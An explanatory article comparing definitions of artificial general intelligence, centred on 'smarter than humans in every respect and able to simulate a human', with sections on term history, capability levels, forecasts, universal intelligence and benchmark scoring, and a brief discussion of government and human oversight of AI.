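# Artificial general intelligence as a system smarter than humans in every respect and able to simulate a human: definitions and why they matter for oversight

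## The two-part definition and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system with abilities as broad as a person's. Its opposite is a narrow system, such as a chess program, which may beat every human at one task but cannot attempt any other. Researchers, companies and legislators use the term, but they disagree about how broad and how good the abilities have to be, and which people the system has to match or beat.

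One very strong definition of AGI is a system that is (1) smarter than humans in every respect and (2) able to simulate a human. The first part requires the system to do better than people at every ability that belongs to intelligence, such as proving theorems, bargaining, or noticing that a friend is upset. If people remain better at even one of these abilities, the system does not qualify. The definition does not specify which people the system is compared with (a typical adult, the best specialist, or all of humanity working together) or how much better it has to be.

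The second half of the definition requires the system to be able to simulate a human. It does not specify which human, how accurate the simulation must be, or whether it must reproduce more than outward behaviour. A system has to satisfy both halves. A perfect simulation of an average adult would not qualify, because it would be no smarter than that adult, though many researchers would call it AGI. A machine that was smarter than humans in every respect but could not simulate one would not qualify either, if such a machine is possible.

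### Where the term came from

The field has used the verb "simulate" since its beginning. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* quotes the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth study, the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. Its organisers conjectured that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to simulate a set of faculties rather than a person. In the following decades, most progress came in systems for single tasks such as chess, medical diagnosis or forecasting.

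The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared four decades later in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off an unstable arms race between states. Gubrud used the phrase for systems that match or beat the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. He thought people had slowed weapons development during the Cold War because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars, and that machines able to replace them would remove this limit.

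Gubrud's test is whether a system can replace a human on the job. His definition does not require the system to simulate a person. He wrote that such systems might be modeled on the human brain but did not have to be, and that they did not have to be conscious.

Gubrud's definition also requires only that a system rival the human brain, but he expected machines to go further: "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability." A computer that could reason like a person would do so without breaks or distraction, with direct access to databases and fast calculation, and its owners could copy it without educating each copy for 20 years. This argument explains how a definition about matching people can become one about exceeding them. Gubrud treated exceeding people as a prediction about systems that met his definition.

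Today's use of the term comes from a separate coinage. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out in 2005, and Goertzel did not hear about Gubrud's earlier use until some years after adopting the phrase.

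The new label was partly a criticism of other AI research. Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, had impressed the public, but some researchers felt that colleagues were training computers to master games and forgetting the field's original goal. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes "AGI" as an attempt to return to that goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the term as a pejorative that arbitrarily split the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else.

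Goertzel has doubts about the word "general". He writes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, because any actual system will handle some kinds of problem better than others. Such a system could still be smarter than humans in every respect, as the first half of the two-part definition requires, but only if it outperformed them even at its weakest skill.

### The first half is closer to superintelligence

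Around the time of Gubrud's paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". These fields include social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. Under this definition, a superintelligence could be a computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue, and it may or may not have experiences. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom did not regard them as intellects, and they do much worse than one brain in many fields. For instance, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

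Most definitions of AGI require far less than this. None is formally recognised, as Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence* notes, but the common ones are similar. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a system that "equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks". *AGI*, a briefing from the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives the usual definition as matching or exceeding human-level capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter is stricter in one way, because it requires systems to "outperform humans", but only at "most economically valuable work".

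These definitions let a system fall short of people on some tasks, and all except the one in OpenAI's charter let it match people rather than outperform them. The first half of the two-part definition allows neither, which puts it much closer to Bostrom's superintelligence than to ordinary AGI. METR likewise treats superintelligence as something AGI might lead to, and describes it as a system more capable of intellectual tasks than 100% of skilled humans.

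The two-part definition differs from Bostrom's, and neither is strictly stronger. A system slightly better than a typical adult at everything would satisfy the first half on a lenient reading of "humans", but it would fall far short of the best human brains, which are Bostrom's benchmark. A system far ahead of the best scientists, engineers and negotiators but poor at judging jokes could still meet Bostrom's standard of "practically every field", though it would not be smarter than humans in "every respect".

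In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, George Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, as saying that many people now use "AGI" for the stronger idea, which he would call superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. On this view, a weak form of AGI has existed for years, and the two-part definition describes a system at the far end of both dimensions.

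### Three meanings of "simulate a human"

The second half is harder to place, because "simulate a human" can mean at least three things.

*Behavioural imitation* means producing behaviour that observers take for a person's. In the Turing test, the standard example, a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and has to decide whether a human is at the other end. The Loebner Prize competition ran this test. According to *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, fooling the judges required programs to simulate human typing errors, perhaps more than it required intelligence. The two parts of the definition conflict slightly here, because the errors improve the imitation by making the program type worse.

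*Individual prediction* is forecasting what one particular person would say or do. Suppose a program receives long interviews with a nurse and then has to fill in a political questionnaire the way she would. Its score is the number of her real answers it predicts correctly. The program does not need to pass for her, and it could work purely by ticking boxes. A chatbot that strangers take for human may still be unable to predict how this nurse votes.

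*Brain emulation* means reproducing the inner workings of a particular brain in software. Bostrom's paper estimates the computing power needed for a closely related project, simulating a human brain neuron by neuron. He assumed about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 5 × 10<sup>3</sup> synapses each (the junctions between neurons), about 10<sup>2</sup> signals per synapse per second, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, and Bostrom put the requirement at roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10<sup>14</sup> for the whole brain by extrapolating from the retina, whose work engineers already knew how to do on a computer.

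These estimates differ a thousandfold because they assume the simulation must keep different amounts of detail. Bostrom thought that a program with the same function could eventually replace whole modules of 1,000 neurons and use less computation. This simplification was enough for him because he wanted the performance of a human brain, not a copy of a particular one. Emulating a specific person would require a map of that person's wiring, and the simplification might lose details that matter.

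A successful emulation could presumably also imitate a person and predict what they would do, but a system could do either without being an emulation. A system that "can simulate a human" might therefore be a decent chat program, a good forecaster, or an achievement of neuroscience that has little to do with how engineers build AI today.

### Language models and benchmarks

Engineers today mostly build systems around large language models. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes such a model as a machine that predicts the next token. A token is a word or a piece of one, so "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". Given some text, the model assigns likelihoods to the possible next tokens, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until it has a whole answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output)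 to improve its predictions on a large amount of text.

People originally wrote most of that text, so a language model learns to continue what a person was writing. This is one reason the second half of the definition, the ability to simulate a human, is less exotic than it sounds. Training on text also lends some support to the first half, being smarter than humans in every respect. Agüera y Arcas argues in Musser's article that predicting the next word takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, which is why a model trained on one narrow task can attempt an open-ended range of others. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, is unconvinced. He says a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet to become intelligent.

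Researchers check such claims with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark lets people compare one system with another and, if humans have taken the same test, with humans. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without written instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to its task, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The score depends on both the model and the software around it, so anyone using a benchmark to judge whether a system is "smarter than humans" first has to decide which setup counts.

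### Two kinds of oversight

"Oversight" also has two meanings that people easily confuse. *Government oversight* is public authorities supervising AI developers through reporting duties, tests, licences or bans. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives the American example of Executive Order 14110, which required companies training large models to share their safety test results with the government. The order was the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at the development of the most advanced AI, and the government had revoked it by the time of the paper.

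*Human supervision of a system* is people checking, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes supervision of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, as monitoring them in real time and overriding them where necessary. The usual tools have limits. An automatic kill switch works only if someone has foreseen the events that should trigger it, and an agent in a novel situation may do something nobody foresaw. Rolling a system back requires a known safe state. Supervision is also expensive, and it reduces the independence that makes the agent useful.

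Either kind of oversight can exist without the other. A company might watch its agents closely and report nothing to any authority, or it might give a government thorough test results even though its own staff cannot keep up with what its agents are doing. The two-part definition also raises a different problem for each kind. A machine smarter than people in every respect would be better than its human supervisors at the skills they use to catch its mistakes. For a government, the more immediate problem is deciding which developers the rules apply to.

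### Why the wording has consequences

The choice of definition once mattered mainly to researchers, but money is now at stake too. Briefly's *The Man Who Invented AGI* describes a 2025 deal between OpenAI and Microsoft that depended on what happens if OpenAI achieves AGI. One of the definitions based on economic effects that METR lists, which press reports attributed to the same two companies in 2024, is AI that generates $100 billion in profits. A system could meet that definition by being extremely good at a few lucrative jobs, and a machine that satisfied the two-part definition would not meet it if the laboratory that built it never sold access.

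Public claims about AGI also depend on its definition. The heads of Nvidia and OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but the AGI Society noted that neither specified a definition or a test. Listeners then supply their own definition, often a strong one. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* mentions high-school students who avoid whole fields of study because they expect AGI to make those fields pointless, and chief executives who invest on the assumption that AI will soon be more capable than is likely.

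A bill such as the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has to define its terms precisely enough for developers to tell, before they build a system, whether the bill would prohibit it.

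## How definitions compare a machine with people

A definition of AGI that compares a machine with people has to settle four things. The first is the comparison group, which could be typical adults, trained specialists or everyone alive. The second is the range of tasks, which could be paid work, anything a person can do by thinking, or physical jobs as well. The third is how many of those tasks the machine must do to the required standard ("most", "a broad range", "every"). The fourth is whether that standard means matching people, beating them or far exceeding them.

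Many definitions do not fully specify which humans the machine is compared with, on which tasks, or under what conditions of access and effort. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, gives the example "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which leaves all three open. The conditions are easy to overlook. A translator with a dictionary and a free afternoon will do better than the same translator with neither, so a machine might beat the translator only in the second case.

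Aguilera Briones also tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 and five families of definitions. The claim held under one family, failed under three, and was undecided under the economic one for lack of evidence about how much labour the systems replace. The exact tally deserves little weight because one author did the scoring, but the evidence was the same for every family.

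### The OpenAI charter and high-level machine intelligence

The best-known definition used by a company is in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Humans" could mean the people who now do a job or adults picked at random, and the difference matters a lot. "Most" is also unclear, because one could count work by hours, wages or number of occupations. A system that did all the world's programming and legal work would cover a larger share of wages than of hours.

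*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) praises OpenAI's definition for offering economic value as a possible yardstick and for ignoring how the machine works inside. It objects that some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. It also suggests that OpenAI probably did not mean to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

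OpenAI has not kept to one wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This wording omits autonomy and work and is much closer to the first half of the two-part definition, though "generally" allows exceptions. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published that year put less emphasis on AGI than the charter did.

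Surveys of AI researchers often use a different target, "high-level machine intelligence". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 researchers, defined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Stewart and colleagues used the same wording in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers conducted in autumn 2023. They told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is itself the advantage, such as being accepted as a juror, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them.

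This target is stricter than the charter's because it replaces "most" with "every" and adds a condition on cost. A machine that did every job better than people but cost ten times their wages would not qualify, though it could still be smarter than humans in every respect. Conversely, a brilliant machine that could not wire a house would not qualify as high-level machine intelligence, but it might satisfy the first half of the two-part definition if intelligence does not include manual dexterity.

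### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Shane Legg, rate systems on two dimensions instead of setting a single threshold. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with people. *Generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance, and on this dimension they class each system as narrow or general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

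| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generator DALL-E 2 |
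| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (predicting the shapes of proteins) |

To rate a system at Level 2 or above on a task, an evaluator finds where it would rank among a sample of adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, the sample includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. The system's general rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, which made it an "Emerging AGI". That rating is now three years old and does not apply to current systems.

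"Competent AGI" (Level 2) is more demanding than its name suggests, because the sample of people used for comparison changes from task to task. Such a system would write as well as the median fluent writer, program as well as the median programmer and translate as well as the median translator. It would therefore have a broader range of skills than almost anyone, though specialists would often beat it in their own fields.

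The scheme does not specify what share of tasks counts as "most". Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. Even Level 5, which they call artificial superintelligence, requires a system to outperform all humans at a wide range of tasks, not at every task, so it allows a few weaknesses, as Bostrom's definition does.

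Morris and colleagues require some abilities that a list of ordinary tasks might miss. A general system should be able to learn new skills, since no developer can prepare it for every use. It should also know when to ask for help and be able to work out what people think. A system can qualify without being deployed if it demonstrates that it can do the tasks, so it would still count if legal or safety rules kept it off the market.

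Autonomy has a separate scale of six levels, from no AI, through AI as a tool, to AI as a fully independent agent. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people choose how much to allow. A laboratory could build a general system with Level 4 capability and use it only as a tool. Morris and colleagues place the charter's definition at about Level 4, but this system would arguably not meet that definition, because the charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous".

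Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, build on this scheme but object that generality comes in degrees. Forecasting a system's effects, they argue, requires knowing how narrow or general it is, and the two columns do not record that. They propose a scale from G.0 to G.5:

- **G.0:** no ability to perform a task in any domain.
- **G.1:** one specific task, such as a single game.
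- **G.2:** a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- **G.3:** several domains that call on different cognitive abilities.
- **G.4:** the majority of human cognitive domains.
- **G.5:** the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

AlphaGo gets a rating of G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car gets G.2, a difference that is lost if both are called "narrow". ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools both get G.3. The car is the most autonomous of the four but not the most general, which is another reason to treat autonomy and generality separately.

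The objection seems right about the two columns, though Morris and colleagues already define generality as a range of tasks, and a range can be wider or narrower. The new scale is most useful at the top, where it distinguishes "most" domains (G.4) from "every" domain (G.5). It is weaker on performance, because a G.4 rating means that a system operates successfully in most domains but does not specify whose performance counts as success. Judging whether a machine is smarter than humans therefore requires both scales.

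### The definitions side by side

The table below compares the definitions on the four choices. It includes two of the general levels from Levels of AGI because these levels differ so much.

| Definition | Comparison group | Range of tasks | How many | Margin | Added conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter | "Humans", not specified | Economically valuable work | Most | Outperform | High autonomy |
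| Competent AGI (Level 2) | Adults with the relevant skill | Non-physical tasks | Most, probably a very high share | Reach at least the 50th percentile | Ability to learn new skills |
| Artificial superintelligence (Level 5) | All humans | Non-physical tasks | Most, probably a very high share | Outperform 100% | Ability to learn new skills |
| High-level machine intelligence | Human workers | All tasks, except where being human is the advantage | Every | Better and cheaper | No human help |
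| Two-part definition | "Humans", not specified | Every ability that belongs to intelligence | Every | Smarter, by an unspecified amount | Ability to simulate a human |

Other authors add conditions about project length and autonomy. METR's working definition requires a system to do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last months. Project length matters because a system could excel at every one-hour task and still fail at a long project. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) places the greatest power and risk in systems that combine high autonomy, high intelligence and high generality. On that view, a machine that knew everything but only answered questions would lack autonomy.

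### One machine, three people, five tasks

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A machine, an accountant, a nurse and a mathematician take the same five tests, each marked out of 100.

| Task | Machine | Accountant | Nurse | Mathematician | Middle human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | 95 | 20 | 10 | 90 | 20 |
| Preparing a tax return | 85 | 90 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
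| Translating a letter | 90 | 30 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Bargaining over a price | 60 | 75 | 55 | 35 | 55 |
| Noticing that a friend is upset | 30 | 50 | 95 | 40 | 50 |

If the middle of the three people's scores counts as typical, the machine meets the standard "beats a typical person at most tasks", because it is ahead on four of the five tasks. It fails the standard "beats some person at every task", because all three people are better at noticing that a friend is upset. It also fails "beats every person at every task", and by a wider margin, because it outscores all three people only at theorems and translation.

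Now suppose an update slightly improves the machine's weakest skill, noticing an upset friend, raising that score from 30 to 45. The machine now outscores the mathematician on that task, so it beats some person at every task. It still beats a typical person at most tasks, and it still does not beat every person at every task.

Beating some person at every task does not imply beating a typical person at most tasks, or vice versa. A machine that scored one point more than the weakest person on each test would beat somebody on every test but lose to the typical person each time.

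Adding people to the comparison group can only make the "every person" standard harder to meet and the "some person" standard easier. If the group is all of humanity, beating some person at every task is almost trivial. Beating every person requires beating the best specialist in each field, which no human could do because no one is the best in the world at everything.

Restricting the group to skilled people changes the result again. The machine comfortably beats the middle score for tax returns, but Levels of AGI would compare it only with people who have the relevant skill. If the accountant is the only such person, the machine loses. The result also depends on the margin required. If the machine has to win by at least ten points, its lead over the mathematician at theorems is too small, and translation is the only task at which it still beats everyone.

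Averages can hide all of this. Before the update, the machine averages 72 and the best of the three people averages 55, so a journalist could truthfully write that it outscored every human who took the tests. The definition "smarter than humans in every respect" rules out averaging across tasks. Even on a lenient reading, in which "humans" means a typical person, this machine doesn't meet the definition because it falls short on a single task.

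### Whether people can be the measure of generality

All the definitions in the comparison table measure machines against people. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a mistake because human ability is itself specialised. Evolution made people good at what their survival depended on, such as moving around and understanding what they see. People find these tasks easy and chess hard, although chess is the much easier task for a computer.

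Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. A modern computer program can beat him, and such a program is not particularly hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans as a whole are bad at it. In their view, people seem general to themselves because they cannot see their own blind spots. Defining generality as whatever humans can do and then calling humans general is circular.

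They do not think a wider definition would help, because no system could qualify if "general" meant able to do anything computable. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. They also point out that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose an alternative, *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which means a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. Suppose one system prepares perfect tax returns but can learn nothing else, while another starts with no knowledge of tax and overtakes the best accountants within a day, then does the same in medicine. The second system would rank higher on their measure,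 even though the first would initially do better on a test of tax skills. They expect adaptable systems to specialise, and doubt that the AI used to predict protein structures should also fold laundry.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. On their view, a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides disagree about whether such limits count. With unlimited time and paper, Carlsen could work through a chess program's calculations by hand and play exactly as well as it does. That ability counts under Hassabis's idea of generality but not under Goldfeder and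 colleagues'.

Another, more practical reply is that humans are the only available example of general intelligence, and without them it is hard to know what a test of general ability should contain. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this reply to Morris and colleagues and to Hendrycks and colleagues, who score AI systems on ten cognitive domains.

A human yardstick can be useful even though this reply does not show that humans are general in any absolute sense. Whether a machine could replace or outwit the people who supervise it depends on how it compares with those people, not on what share of all computable problems it can solve. The objection is therefore stronger against the word "general" than against the first half of the two-part definition, which requires a machine to be smarter than humans but does not assume that humans are good at everything.

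Superhuman adaptable intelligence is also defined by comparison with people, since its target is to exceed humans at any task they can do. Goldfeder and colleagues do not specify what makes a task useful. Measuring the speed of learning still requires someone to choose which skills, and how wide a range of them, the system has to learn. Their strongest point is probably the distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire it. The phrase "smarter than humans in every respect" does not settle whether a machine that would need a day's training to beat the best accountant is already smarter than that accountant.

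### How the definition moves forecast dates

Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how it is defined. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when machines would be able to automate a given share of the tasks humans are paid to do. The median forecast gave a 50% chance of automating 90% of tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years, so the forecast time doubled when the threshold rose from most tasks to nearly all of them.

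The gap was larger in the survey by Grace and colleagues. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047. When asked separately about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, they gave a 50% date of 2116. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising and could not identify its cause. The people who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem further away.

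A change of wording can move a forecast date by decades even when the meaning hardly changes. The question's format also matters. Respondents who were given a probability and asked for a year put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while the answers of those given a year and asked for a probability implied 34 years. These 2023 forecasts are better evidence of how wording affects answers than of when such machines will arrive.

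The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert expected AI to succeed by 2030 at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, and gave 2050 as the date for AGI. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 2028 for the software tasks and 2047 for AGI.

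To meet the AGI question's criteria, a commercially available system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Falling short in a single occupation would delay the date. The dates also assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely.

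The two questions differ in more than breadth, and nobody would call the software milestone AGI, but the same panel expected excellence in all fields about 20 years after excellence in one. The software milestone may arrive sooner than the panel forecast. Before the survey closed, METR measured an 80% success rate for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on tasks of just over three hours, which was already within the range that the median forecasters had expected for the end of the year.

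Some forecasters avoid the problem by dating several milestones separately. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) starts with an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestones are an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence. Trackers that combine many people's forecasts have to fit different targets under one definition. FutureSearch uses "most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans", which its author admits is a bit of a stretch for some of the researchers included.

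Agreeing on a definition would remove only part of the disagreement between AGI forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because the researcher is forecasting when a capability will exist and the economist is forecasting when it will change the economy. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition.

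## How general ability is scored

A definition that covers many abilities needs a rule for combining the results into one verdict. Someone has to choose which tasks count, how much weight each gets, and how far a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. Depending on the rule, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scores either 57% or about 24% from nearly identical test results.

### Universal intelligence

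Shane Legg, who suggested the phrase "Artificial General Intelligence", also worked on a measure that does not mention people at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes actions and gets observations and rewards in return, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. An environment is whatever responds to those actions, such as a game or a maze. Their formula is:

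$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its universal intelligence.
- $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
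- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that gets the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. An agent that gets half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third scores about 0.078, 80 times as much. This is why Deep Blue, which could only play chess, has very low universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

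The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. People who answer 10 are applying Occam's razor, and giving simple environments more weight raises the scores of agents that do the same.

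Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly for a real system. Finding $K(\mu)$ requires ruling out every program shorter than the best one found so far, but there is no general method for telling whether a program that is still running will ever stop. A practical test could generate environments at random and weight the results, but it would cover only a finite sample. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that longer and longer calculations approach the true value.

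The weights also depend on the choice of reference computer. A different reference computer changes the length of the shortest programs, which can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, but they had no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the mathematics. Without Occam's razor, it is hard to see why these weights are better than many others.

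Universal intelligence is little help in deciding whether a machine is smarter than humans in every respect. Legg and Hutter do not know how a human would score, and they suggest that people might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. More importantly, $\Upsilon$ is a weighted sum, so a machine could score higher than every person and still do worse than them in some environments. These may well include the environments people care about most, such as a conversation with an upset friend. Any program that describes such a conversation is presumably very long, so skill at it would add almost nothing to the total.

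### The ten-domain score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. The model has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those.

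Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. A score of 100% means AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4% | 10% |
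| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out whether a shopper knows that the crisps inside a can are mouldy | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
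| Auditory processing | Decide whether two invented words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%. Both figures are now out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relied on the published scores in November 2026.

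The framework specifies tasks but lets graders choose the test questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. A developer therefore cannot raise the score just by training a model on one fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise evaluators to reword questions to catch models that have seen the originals. However, two careful graders may reach different totals.

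GPT-5 had an uneven profile, with full marks in reading, writing and mathematics and none for storing new memories. Developers froze such models after training, so the models could not learn anything lasting from users. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), by one of the framework's co-authors and a colleague, describes other gaps. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in a test of obscure facts. On a set of spatial puzzles it scored 70.8%, against 88.9% for the average person. Profiles remain uneven in 2026. The AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra scores of 97.6% on very hard mathematics and 41.4% on a test called AutomationBench, although the two tests do not share a scale.

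Poor vision probably caused GPT-5 to lose points in several domains. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. The models could apparently do much of the reasoning but had trouble seeing the puzzle. Poor vision can lower a system's scores in visual processing, reasoning, working memory and speed, so the ten domains may have quite unequal effects on the total even though they are weighted equally.

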